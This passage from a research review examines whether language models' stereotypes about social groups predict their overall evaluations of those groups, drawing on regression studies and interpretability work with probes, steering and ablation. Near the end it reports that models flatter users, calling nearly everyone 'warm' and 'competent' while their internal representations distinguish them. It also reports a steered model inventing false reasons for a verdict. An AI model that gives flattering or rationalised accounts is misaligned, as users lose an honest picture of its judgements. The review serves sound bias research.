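Representativeness also had its own effect in the second regression. With direction held constant, GPT-3.5 gave lower ratings to groups it described more in terms of Warmth (a coefficient of −0.396) and higher ratings to groups it described more in terms of Competence (0.640). Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that this is because stereotypes about Warmth tend to be more negative than others. After the interactions were added, however, the Competence effect was no longer significant in GPT-3.5 and became negative in SBERT. These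 results are therefore not good evidence that describing a group more in terms of competence raises its valence whether the group is described as competent or incompetent.

### Equal direction, different weight

The third regression implies that two groups can be equally cold on average and still differ in valence. If two groups both have a Warmth direction of −0.5, but one has a Warmth share of 0.4 and the other 0.1, the first group's predicted rating is about 0.39 points lower, all else equal.

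GPT-3.5's lists contain pairs like this. Nicolas and Caliskan give the example of welfare recipients and unemployed people. Warmth made up a much larger share of the words for welfare recipients, while the Warmth directions of the two groups were both negative and did not differ significantly. However, the directions differed by 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by convention and probably missed significance only because each group had few terms. Christians and Hindus are a better example, because they differed by 0.08 standard deviations in Warmth direction and by 3.38 in Warmth representativeness (the share of words about Warmth).

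In both models, direction and its square explained only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in representativeness across all the groups. Direction and representativeness were more closely related when the researchers replaced group terms with surnames common among Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. For GPT-3.5, direction explained 37 per cent of the variation in representativeness for Warmth and 27 per cent for Competence. Even so, Hispanic and White surnames had similar Competence directions (0.93 and 0.88), but Competence made up 31 per cent of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43 per cent for White ones.

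The regressions on general valence used only the group terms, so they don't show whether a model's evaluation of "Hispanic people" carries over to a person called Hernandez. That question matters more in practice because a model that reads job applications mostly sees names.

### All fourteen dimensions

Warmth and Competence leave out much of what models associate with groups. In their taxonomy study, Nicolas and Caliskan collected words for the same groups from GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. These two dimensions accounted for 54 to 63 per cent of the words, while all 14 dimensions, including Ability and Geography, accounted for about 90 per cent.

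The first predictor was the average valence of the words in a group's list, whatever the words were about. The next step added the representativeness of every dimension, along with its direction, or its valence where the dictionaries had no direction.

| Share of variation in the valence rating explained by | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence of the words | 24.0% | 27.5% | 28.9% |
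| All dimensions | 52.6% | 42.6% | 34.3% |

The rating depends on what the words are about as well as on how pleasant they are. No single dimension dominated, but Morality had the highest correlation with the rating in GPT-3.5 (0.24) and Llama 3 (0.17). In Mixtral, Morality (0.21) came just behind Ability (0.22). Nicolas and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern in people, whose overall impressions of others depended more on morality than on sociability.

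The figures in the bottom row may be too high. The regression had about 30 predictors, two for each of 14 dimensions and two for other content. The data included over a thousand terms, but these cover only 87 groups, and many are near-duplicates, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire". With just 87 independent cases, 30 useless predictors would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Nicolas and Caliskan reduced this risk with a regularised regression, which shrinks the weight of weak predictors. They chose the amount of shrinkage by how well the regression predicted terms it had not been fitted to. That works properly only if all the terms for a group are held out together. Otherwise the regression can predict "millionaire" because it was fitted to "wealthy". The gain of 5 percentage points for Llama 3 could easily have arisen this way. The gain of 29 points for GPT-3.5 is harder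 to dismiss, and content also mattered in the regressions on Warmth and Competence, which did take the grouping of terms into account.

The length of the list also affects the predictors. Sociability accounted for 7.8 per cent of the first words in the lists and 17.5 per cent of the fiftieth. A researcher who asks for five words will therefore get a smaller share of words about Sociability than one who asks for fifty, although Nicolas and Caliskan found that the other dimensions changed much less.

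### More positive words, but not equal ones

The two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, used words that were much more positive than the words people use. The next table gives the average valence of the words in five of the dimensions, on a scale from −1 to +1. The Llama 3 lists came from the base model.

| Dimension | People | The two chatbots | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.06 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.07 |
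| Sociability | 0.04 | 0.22 to 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Morality | −0.02 | 0.27 to 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Emotion | −0.06 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Health | −0.31 | 0.18 to 0.22 | −0.07 |

Post-training probably explains the gap between the chatbots and the base model. The models' valence scores correlated weakly with people's, at 0.23 and 0.27 for the chatbots and 0.11 for Llama 3.

A general shift toward praise does not necessarily weaken the link between traits and ratings. If every group's words became more positive by the same amount, the groups would keep their order and the regression would give the same result. The chatbots' lists still differed by group. For instance, the chatbots used more negative words for poor people than for rich people on most dimensions.

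Groups with similar valence can also be stereotyped differently, so valence alone is not enough to infer the stereotypes. GPT-3.5 used more words about Sociability for women than for men, though the words were about equally positive. Its words for gay people were more often about membership of a social group, while its words for heterosexual people were more often about being "average" or "normal".

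### The 2025 version of the taxonomy

*What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), a later version of the taxonomy study, kept the 87 groups, the 14 dimensions and the three older models, and added ChatGPT 4.5. The researchers asked the models for "personal" stereotypes as well as cultural ones. The resulting taxonomies overlapped heavily, although some models and prompts differed in how often each dimension came up. The words also predicted the content of stories the models told about the groups in an unrelated task. These results are evidence that the lists are more than an artefact of one prompt.

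The prediction of general valence was one of the main results in the abstract of the 2024 version, but the 2025 abstract leaves it out. ChatGPT 4.5 has stereotypes along the same 14 dimensions as GPT-3.5, but they may not predict its ratings as well. If the ratings became uniformly cautious, the stereotypes would no longer predict them, even if the dimensions stayed the same.

### Is the chatbot only agreeing with itself?

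GPT-3.5 supplied both the traits and the ratings, so the result is partly circular. If post-training had made the model's output more careful about some groups than others, the model would list kinder words for those groups and also rate them higher. The traits and ratings would then correlate even if neither depended on the other.

The regression also cannot show whether a model derives its rating from a group's traits or has an overall evaluation and assigns traits to match, because Nicolas and Caliskan's results would look much the same either way. Yang and colleagues' experiments with invented groups showed that people do the latter to some extent.

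Nicolas and Caliskan included SBERT partly to show that the pattern did not depend on one model or method. SBERT has no chatbot post-training, so its scores can't reflect training to give polite answers. But the traits it associates with a group and the group's valence score both come from the same vector. If that vector lies close to "kind" and "honest", it will usually lie close to the standard pleasant words too, because pleasant words tend to lie near one another. The method itself therefore produces some link between the trait and valence scores.

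Comparing the models with people is a better test, because the outcome then comes from people instead of the model. Nicolas and Caliskan used the words from each model to predict the ratings from their survey of Americans, for the 506 terms they could match.

| Share of variation explained in | Words from GPT-3.5 | Words from SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own valence scores | 31.6% | 33.7% |
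| People's ratings | 32.2% | 16.7% |

GPT-3.5's words predicted people's ratings as well as they predicted its own, which suggests that the link is not only the chatbot's consistency with itself. For SBERT, the figure for people's ratings was half the figure for its own, as expected if part of the link were geometrical. In the taxonomy study, the average valence of GPT-3.5's words explained 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings and 24 per cent of the variation in its own. This also suggests more than self-consistency, but the comparison is less clean because people's ratings were for whole groups, and averaging over a group's terms removes noise.

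The interaction was also less consistent when people supplied the ratings. With GPT-3.5's words, it was strong for Warmth (1.198) but not significant for Competence (0.280). Competence direction mattered regardless of how much of the list was about Competence.

### Whose evaluation is it?

Although the match with people's ratings answers one objection, it strengthens another, that the regression may describe public opinion rather than the model's own evaluations. The prompts for both traits and ratings were about American society. Perhaps Americans' views of groups follow from widely shared stereotypes, and GPT-3.5 learned both the views and the stereotypes from its training text.

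Nicolas and Caliskan checked this by asking for characteristics "that you believe describe" the group and using a more direct system prompt, and their conclusions held. In the taxonomy study they add that a language model may not distinguish much between cultural stereotypes and "personal" ones, since it has no personal experience. The overlap between the two kinds of prompt in the 2025 version supports this. However, the direct wording they quote is for the list of traits. The valence rating is more important here, and asking for it directly would be a harder test.

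Other research shows that questions about other people's views can produce stereotypes that are absent from direct answers. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots. Some participants said what they saw themselves, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or introverts, would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks, except that for the first they were told to answer as a member of the group. GPT-4o mini then tried to identify which of two groups the answers belonged to, using only the words in them. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

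| Correct guesses, across five pairs of groups | Own descriptions | Predictions about a group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49 to 60% | 65 to 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 to 77% | 85 to 99.9% |

People exaggerated small differences, while the models produced stark differences that had little to do with their own direct answers or with what members of the groups really saw. Further training on the participants' responses did not fix this. The pattern was similar when Llama 3.2 made the guesses.

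Zhao and colleagues studied how groups see pictures rather than how society sees groups, so their result doesn't transfer directly. But it is a reason to distrust the phrase "most Americans would think". The phrase may prompt a caricature of the group in both the list and the rating, which would then agree more closely than two careful descriptions would.

### A mismatch that helps

Llama 3's traits came from the base model and its ratings from the post-trained version, because the base model mostly failed to answer the rating question. This makes Llama 3 a poor comparison with the other two models. If its traits predicted its ratings less well, this could be because post-training had changed the ratings, while the traits still came from the base model.

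The mismatch is also a partial check on circularity, since the version that supplied the traits did not supply the ratings. The average valence of the words explained 28.9 per cent of the variation, slightly more than in the two chatbots that supplied both. A shared habit of polite answering therefore cannot explain the whole link, at least in Llama 3. The check is not fully independent, because the two versions share the same original training. The smaller gain from adding all the dimensions may be due to the mismatch.

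### How much overlap is built in?

Warmth and valence overlap as concepts, so even a perfect study would find some relation between them. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) cites earlier work that treats valence as the largest component of warmth. Calling a group "honest" or "cruel" already largely evaluates it. Political and religious Beliefs are a better test of an empirical link, because their direction was almost unrelated to their valence in people's free answers. In the taxonomy study, Beliefs significantly predicted the ratings in GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, but were dropped from the regression for Llama 3.

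Some measures of valence can't test whether it follows from stereotype content, because they define valence by a group's associations. Abramski and colleagues, for example, scored each group by the pleasantness of the words associated with it. They justify this by pointing out that free associations correlate with stable implicit attitudes in people. That is a reasonable ground for using the method, but its results can't be evidence that valence and content are related.

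The choice of groups may strengthen the link between traits and ratings for a similar reason. The 87 groups include criminals, drug addicts, the homeless and the educated, along with ethnic and religious groups. Criminals are people who have broken the law, so words such as "dishonest" will naturally go together with a low rating, and this is not evidence of prejudice. Nicolas and Caliskan acknowledge the problem of associations that come from a term's definition, and give "rich" and "poor" as examples. Such groups lie at the extremes of both traits and ratings, where they have the most influence on a regression. The link could be much weaker among groups defined only by ancestry, religion or gender.

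When a model gives a low rating to people described by a slur, it may be responding to the offensiveness of the word, which may also affect the list of traits. The survey of Americans left out slurs, which is another reason to give more weight to the comparison with people's ratings.

### What the traits leave unexplained

Warmth and Competence explained only about a third of the variation in GPT-3.5's ratings, and all the dimensions together explained about half. People's ratings of four dimensions did not predict their evaluations much better.

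Better measurement would probably shrink this remainder, so it would be wrong to call it prejudice. The ratings were whole numbers, so much of the finer variation was lost. The dictionaries didn't cover about a tenth of the words, and they give the first word in a list the same weight as the fiftieth, although the first is presumably more closely tied to the group. For direction, they score every word at the high end of a dimension as +1, so a mild compliment counts as much as a strong one.

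Real departures from trait content would appear as consistent errors for particular groups. If a group's stereotypes predict a rating of 3.4 and the model gives 2.1, the difference might be chance, but chance errors should vary between prompts and models. If the same group was rated below its prediction under different wordings, with lists of different lengths and in several models, its valence would have some source other than the stereotypes the researchers measured. The regressions on Warmth and Competence already gave each group its own baseline, which is close to what this test needs. The percentages of explained variation leave those baselines out, and they can't show whether the errors fall on particular groups.

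The missing GPT-3.5 data on Black people matter a lot because, without them, we can't tell whether the model's evaluation of Black people matched its stereotypes about them. Data on other groups can't answer that question. The coefficients are probably still sound, since omitting one of 87 groups barely changes an average relation.

### Later evidence

Research on newer models has mostly examined whether bias differs between dimensions, which addresses the question less directly. If a single overall evaluation determined everything a model associates with a group, the model should rate a favoured group higher on every dimension. Fiske and colleagues found that people often rate a group high on one dimension and low on another, and *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Warmth and Competence correlate negatively across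 34 regional identities in all six models tested.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, tested eight models released between 2023 and 2025. In each test the model had to assign ten words, five favourable and five unfavourable, to two labels that stood for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, such as "Olivia" and "Kwame". The score was

bias = share of the advantaged group's words that are favourable + share of the disadvantaged group's words that are unfavourable − 1

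A score of +1 means the advantaged group got all the favourable words and the other group all the unfavourable ones, and −1 means the reverse. The table shows the averages for five of the models.

| Model | Competence | Sociability | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.01 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
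| Llama 3 70B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

All five favoured the advantaged groups on Sociability, but DeepSeek-R1 favoured the disadvantaged groups on Competence. DeepSeek-R1's figures are based on fewer than 200 valid answers per dimension, out of a possible 1,500. Li and colleagues describe Claude as an exception with almost no Sociability bias, but it has the highest score of the eight in their results.

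The three columns differ, however, in how strongly their words express approval or disapproval. The unfavourable words for Morality include "corrupt" and "fraudulent", while those for Sociability include "reserved", "independent" and "contemplative", which many people would take as compliments. A high Sociability score may therefore mean that a model treated the advantaged group as more outgoing, with little judgement about which group was better. The "advantaged" groups also include women, in comparisons with men and with transgender people, so part of the score may reflect the stereotype that women are sociable. Post-trained models may also use words like "quiet" more readily than words like "dishonest".

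Claude's Morality scores averaged −0.01, but this does not indicate neutrality either. Their standard deviation was 0.97, which on a scale from −1 to +1 is possible only if nearly every test ended close to one of the extremes. In those tests, Claude must have given almost all the good words to one side and almost all the bad words to the other, with the advantaged group on the good side about half the time. The average does not show whether Claude consistently favoured some disadvantaged groups and disfavoured others or switched from test to test, a difference that matters a great deal for each group's valence.

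Li and colleagues also included a task that comes closer to measuring general valence. The model thought of a group, described a neutral object such as a chair, and then classified its own description as comedy or tragedy. They treat a high rate of comedy for advantaged groups as a bias, but that rate needs to be compared with the rate for disadvantaged groups. Claude chose comedy for 77.7 per cent of descriptions after thinking of an advantaged group and 78.0 per cent after thinking of a disadvantaged one. Only GPT-4 Turbo (53 and 45 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 (27 and 21 per cent) chose comedy noticeably more often for advantaged groups. In the other six models, the rate was higher for disadvantaged groups, by about one percentage point or less.

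Most of these models seem to have linked advantaged groups with sociable words without any matching difference in emotional tone. If so, at least one kind of stereotype can vary without changing general valence. The comedy task is a weak measure, though, since a sentence about a chair may not be affected by the group mentioned before it. It also pooled all the groups, and Li and colleagues report that descriptions following disability, overweight and mental illness were more often tragic in several models. The published rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to three decimal places in every category, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

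Trait questions and overall associations may differ in valence for some groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) found that language models, like people, gave more negative stereotypes of these minorities in response to survey questions based on the Stereotype Content Model. In the word networks of Abramski and colleagues, however, Llama 3's associations with lesbian and gay people were comparatively positive. A direct comparison would need to run both tasks on the same model with the same group terms.

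## Is valence represented inside the model, and does it differ between groups?

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether its evaluation of a group follows from its stereotypes or the reverse. They have to examine the model's internal computation and then change it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do part of this, but none does all of it for social groups.

### Probes, steering and ablation

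As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector for each token. Researchers call these vectors activations. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some property of the text from an activation h:

prediction = w · h + b

The researcher picks the w and b that best fit labelled examples, such as positive and negative sentences, then tests the formula on new ones. The classifier that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on pleasant and unpleasant words is a probe of this kind. If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

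Finding information about valence in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, because the information may have no effect on the next word. Similarly, a recording of a medical consultation reveals the patient's accent, but this is no evidence that the accent affected the diagnosis.

Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs. Let v be a direction of length one. Steering adds some amount α of that direction, and ablation removes whatever the activation already has of it:

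steering: h + αv

ablation: h − (h · v)v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0). Then the projection h · v is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), whose projection is 5, and ablation gives (3.2, −2.4), whose projection is 0.

Steering tests whether pushing the model's activations along v can change its behaviour, while ablation tests whether its ordinary behaviour depends on v, which is the question that matters for stereotypes. Steering can change behaviour even when ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on the direction, because a strong push may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy produced cheerful text that human raters found mostly coherent (8.45 on a scale up to 10), while steering toward anger produced profane text with a coherence score of 2.43. The anger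 direction clearly affects tone, but such incoherent text reveals little about how the model normally writes angry sentences.

Ablation can also miss information that the model uses, because removing one copy may change nothing if the model holds the same information in other directions, layers or tokens.

### Is there a general direction from bad to good?

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the strongest claim for a representation of valence inside the model, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most from one statement to another. In layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice.

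Lu and his co-authors then derived a second direction from the model's activations while it classified single words as positive or negative. The words' scores on the two directions were strongly correlated (r = 0.964). A third direction, derived from true and false statements about alphabetical order, also closely matched the first (0.995). Because the same direction seemed to track both goodness and truth, they named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

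Steering along this axis changed how strongly the model preferred "correct" to "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its preference between "apple" and "banana". Steering also shifted the model's judgements of news headlines. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested. When they steered Qwen toward agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it argued that "i" comes before "h". So a model can reach a judgement first and then produce reasons to fit it, and an overall evaluation of a group could generate stereotypes in the same way.

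However, the axis may represent only the answer the model is about to give. Each task had one favourable answer ("support", "positive" or "right"), and Lu and colleagues took the activations from the last token, just before the model answered. They expect the axis to have little influence on tasks that do not ask for a verdict. For example, it may not matter when a model drafts a reference for a Muslim applicant, because the model is not asked for a verdict on Muslims.

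*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* derives a valence direction from nine short stories, each about one emotion, without asking for any judgement. The researchers averaged a model's activations over 50 paraphrases of each story and took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. In Qwen3-4B, a random positive sentence from a film review scored higher along this direction than a random negative one about 83 per cent of the time.

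The researchers looked for this direction in 14 models and could not detect it in three older small ones (Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM). Scores on the direction had an average correlation of 0.995 among six sizes of Qwen3, but only 0.585 across model families. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a valence projection means the same thing in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

The direction also holds only a small part of what the models represent about sentiment. A probe with access to all of Qwen3-4B's activations ranked a positive sentence above a negative one 90.9 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed the valence direction and trained a new probe, the figure was 90.7 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who ablates a single direction to test whether valence causes stereotypes, because most of the information remains.

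Models may represent good and bad separately, not as two ends of one scale. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used activation patching, which copies one layer's activations from one run of a model into another. The runs differed only in whether someone had been accepted into a dream PhD programme, rejected from it, or sent an email about it. In three small models, copying activations from the bad-news run had the greatest effect 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the layers, compared with 53 to 66 per cent for the good-news run. The measure of valence is questionable because it compares the probability of words such as "congratulations" with that of supposedly negative words, most of which are only unenthusiastic ("okay", "noted", "fine"). The result may therefore reflect when a model prepares an enthusiastic reply more than how it represents good and bad.

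### When one kind of good affects another

People can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models can too. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each, every one with more grammatical errors than the last. In another set of sentences, each action took place near an object, such as a watch, at one of four price levels. The morality of the action was unrelated to the grammar or the price, and people's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05).

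Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. The table shows correlations for four of the models.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
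| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Moral content distorted ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price did not affect moral ratings. Representations of the three kinds of value overlapped in both base and post-trained models, so post-training alone cannot be the cause of the overlap.

Cho and colleagues also reversed the moral component of Qwen2.5 7B's activations, which raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This suggests that moral information normally interferes with the model's judgements of price. However, reversal is a less clean test than ablation, because it subtracts the component twice, which turns good into bad instead of removing the difference. They chose reversal because ablation had no reliable effect even on moral ratings.

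If this kind of interference also affects social groups, a group with a reputation for dishonesty would seem less able too, even if nothing in the training text questioned its ability. A negative evaluation would then directly produce a stereotype. But Cho and colleagues studied actions and objects, and found that positive or negative sentiment did not explain the link between morality and price, so the interference may come from morality rather than general valence. The interference also cannot be complete, since models, like people, describe some groups as competent but cold.

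### A direction that steers the model but barely matters

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that steering and ablation can give conflicting results. A model moves through a maze described in text, and at a fixed point a wind carries it onto a square worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, the model gets a message three steps earlier saying where the wind will take it. The researchers derived a valence direction from the difference between the average activations after good and bad outcomes.

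Qwen3-4B could do nothing about the wind, but announcing a bad outcome changed about 41 per cent of its moves before the wind came, and announcing a good one changed about 24 per cent. Adding the valence of a bad announcement to runs without one changed 3.8 per cent of moves. This effect was small but real, since random directions of the same length changed at most 1 per cent.

Li and colleagues then removed the valence direction from the runs with an announcement. If the model responded to good and bad news through this direction, its moves after the two kinds of news should have become more alike. The difference between them fell only from 0.313 to 0.303, and removing a random direction left it at 0.314. So the model hardly relied on the valence direction, although it could respond to it.

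This may be partly because Li and colleagues intervened only on the current token, so the model could still recover the news from earlier ones. Removing the direction in three layers reduced the difference by 2 per cent before reinforcement learning, in which the model practised the maze and received rewards for its score, and by 19 per cent afterwards. A model's dependence on valence may therefore vary with the task it was trained for. It would be worth testing whether the same happens to a model trained to rank job applicants.

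The maze results also show that a valence projection can reflect the context of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A direction derived from runs with an announcement lost 45 to 76 per cent of its ability to separate good from bad outcomes in runs without one, even when the model had been told how many points it had gained or lost. If context affects the projection this much when the outcome is known, two social groups might differ in projection because writers mention them in different situations.

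### Do groups differ on a valence direction?

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues (2023) found differences suggesting that models do represent valence differently between social groups, at least in five older models. These results come from probes, and the study did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected.

Zhang and colleagues have since applied the same method to post-trained versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call their framework ReBias-Lens. It uses the same twelve pairs of words, and compares the vector for "person" before and after the model has had to reconsider its answer. If u is the valence projection of "person" in a description, the measure of overall spread is

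Global-VF = mean of (u − average u)² over all descriptions

VF stands for valence fluctuation, and Global-VF is the variance of the projections. For a single pair of words, Local-VF is the gap between the two average projections divided by the standard deviation of u over all descriptions. This is the same standardised difference that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues calculated.

| Model | Average fall in Global-VF after reconsidering |
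|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 | 76.9% |
| Mistral | 73.4% |

These figures look more dramatic than they are because variance is a squared quantity. A 75 per cent fall in variance halves the typical distance from the average.

It is also unclear whether the falls come from correcting bias. The average falls were 89 and 84 per cent with the two instructions that told the models to avoid bias, but still 69 per cent without such guidance. By the second turn, the model has already processed the same description and answered a question about it, and this alone could make the vectors for "person" more alike. A control with the same conversation about, say, comfortable and uncomfortable chairs would show how much of the fall is unrelated to social groups.

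Some of the variation is also harmless. An accurate model of English should represent "stupid" as less pleasant than "smart", but Global-VF counts this as bias, just like a difference between "white" and "black".

Zhang and colleagues report that the differences for single categories often grew. Local-VF moved closer to zero in only 53 per cent of cases in Llama 3.1 and 70 per cent in Qwen2.5, with the other two models in between. But Local-VF is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation (the square root of Global-VF), so it can rise while the gap shrinks. For example, if the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.0, Local-VF rises from 0.5 to 0.6. What Zhang and colleagues call amplification may therefore only mean that one gap shrank less than the others.

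All four models had categories in which Local-VF rose significantly. Zhang and colleagues discuss one example in detail, sexual orientation in Llama 3, using evidence from the model's answers, which do not depend on the denominator. Llama 3 had at first judged some descriptions to contradict common expectations. After reconsidering, it changed 86.5 per cent of these answers to "cannot be evaluated" if the description contained "heterosexual", but only 48.1 per cent if it contained "homosexual". For height, the model started with a larger gap between the two height words, but moved to the neutral option for both.

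Zhang and colleagues switched off single layers around the depth where the smoothing began, to find its source. The variance still fell, so no one layer seems to be responsible. They did not remove the valence direction and check whether the model's answers changed. The smaller projections and the more neutral answers appeared together, but either could occur without the other.

### Representations of Warmth and Competence

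Models may also represent Warmth and Competence separately. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) examined how models rank 98 groups on each dimension. They showed a model two groups at a time and asked which was higher on that dimension, repeating each question and presenting the groups in both orders.

To turn the choices into scores, they used a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group i has a true position u on the dimension and that each judgement of it has some random error, with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing group i over group j is

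P = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If two groups have positions of 1.0 and 0.2 and errors of 0.6 and 0.8, the denominator is 1 and the model should choose the first group with probability Φ(0.8), or 79 per cent. A computer searches for the positions and errors that best fit all the observed choices.

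Thurstone's method uses pairwise choices to separate groups that get the same score in direct ratings. When the model rated each group on a scale, more than a third of the groups got the same Warmth score. The positions from the pairwise choices also predicted choices that the researchers had held back, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B when the prompts asked for reasoning. Rankings from different models agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.92 for Warmth and 0.97 for Competence.

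Llama 3.3 70B rated chief executives and lawyers low on Warmth but high on Competence, and did the reverse for housekeepers and Southerners. A single scale from bad to good cannot produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues sorted the groups into four clusters and asked Llama about emotions toward them. Pity, contempt, envy and admiration were each rated highest for the cluster where Fiske and colleagues' model predicts them. The sorting method would have returned four clusters from any data, so the emotion ratings are better evidence, though they came from the same language model.

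Wu and colleagues then looked for these positions in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained a probe on each head to predict the groups' positions. For the best heads, the predictions correlated with the positions at 0.83 for Warmth and 0.90 for Competence. The model has thousands of heads, so the best will look good partly by luck, but the top 1 per cent still averaged 0.73 and 0.79. Probes trained on groups also scored warm and competent adjectives higher than cold and incompetent ones, so they had not simply memorised the groups.

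In the last step, Wu and colleagues steered the Warmth heads while the model wrote reviews of professors. A classifier scored the reviews for communal language, the vocabulary of care and cooperation. Steering toward Warmth raised the average score from 57.5 to 86.7, and steering toward coldness lowered it to 40.4. The effect varied by group. Steering toward Warmth added 29.6 points for White men and 13.4 for Black men, while steering toward coldness raised the score for Hispanic men by 7.7 points.

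Steering these heads can change how warmly the model writes about people, but without an ablation, this does not show that the model relies on them when it judges a group. Wu and colleagues also did not compare the Warmth direction with a general valence direction. Warm words are nearly always pleasant, so the two directions might be almost the same, and steering toward Warmth might just make the model's writing more positive in general.

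Deas and McKeown (2025) studied models' impressions of individual users in *Artificial Impressions*. They had OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 3 each write about 275,000 messages in the style of users with certain traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Probes trained on a model's activations distinguished warm from cold users in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, and competent from incompetent users in 75 to 85 per cent.

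Direct questions worked much worse. When the user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models nearly always chose "warm" and "competent", so their answers matched the intended trait only 48 to 57 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The base models did not consistently do this, so it may come from post-training. A model can evidently give all users the same flattering answer while its activations still distinguish between them.

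Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to 2,000 messages from real conversations. Depending on the model, the odds of getting a better-rated reply were 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for messages that the probe placed firmly on the warm side as for those it placed firmly on the cold side. For Competence, the odds were 1.4 to 2.5 times as high. Replies to apparently competent users also contained 50 to 69 per cent fewer hedging words. These results are correlations, and a rude message may get a poor reply because it contains little to work with, whether or not the model forms anything like an impression of its author.

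One comparison does concern a social group. In Llama 3.1 8B, tweets in African American Language, a variety of English common among Black Americans, scored lower on both Warmth and Competence than tweets in the mainstream English of White Americans. When Deas and McKeown compared texts with the same content in both varieties, the gap in Competence was still large and the gap in Warmth was still small.

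The probe may have been reacting to spelling. When Llama wrote as an "unintelligent" user, it produced phrases such as "i dont no alot bout computors", and a probe trained on such messages will probably give a low score to any non-standard spelling. If so, the low score would come from a stereotype about how clever people write and would not require any negative evaluation of Black people as a group. The result would still not be harmless, since the model itself linked such spelling with low intelligence.

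### Does valence cause stereotypes, or the reverse?

No published study appears to have shown that one general valence direction causes a model's judgements about the traits of particular groups, or the reverse. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and switched off stereotype-related features one at a time. Between 6 and 18 per cent of the features had similar effects on bias across languages, but none had similar effects across social categories. This is some evidence against a single feature controlling all stereotypes, but a common valence could still be spread over many features.

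A better design could start from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). A model writes about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steer it toward positive or negative valence only while it processes one of the places, then stop steering and ask where it would go next. In the strictest version, the text is identical in every condition, and only the stored activations from earlier in the conversation differ. Five of the seven models still clearly leaned toward a place with positive valence and away from one with negative valence.

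The steering also changed the models' predictions about where a stranger would choose to go, which suggests that the valence had become attached to the place. In the one model family with checkpoints from different training stages, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly when developers trained the model to prefer the better of two answers.

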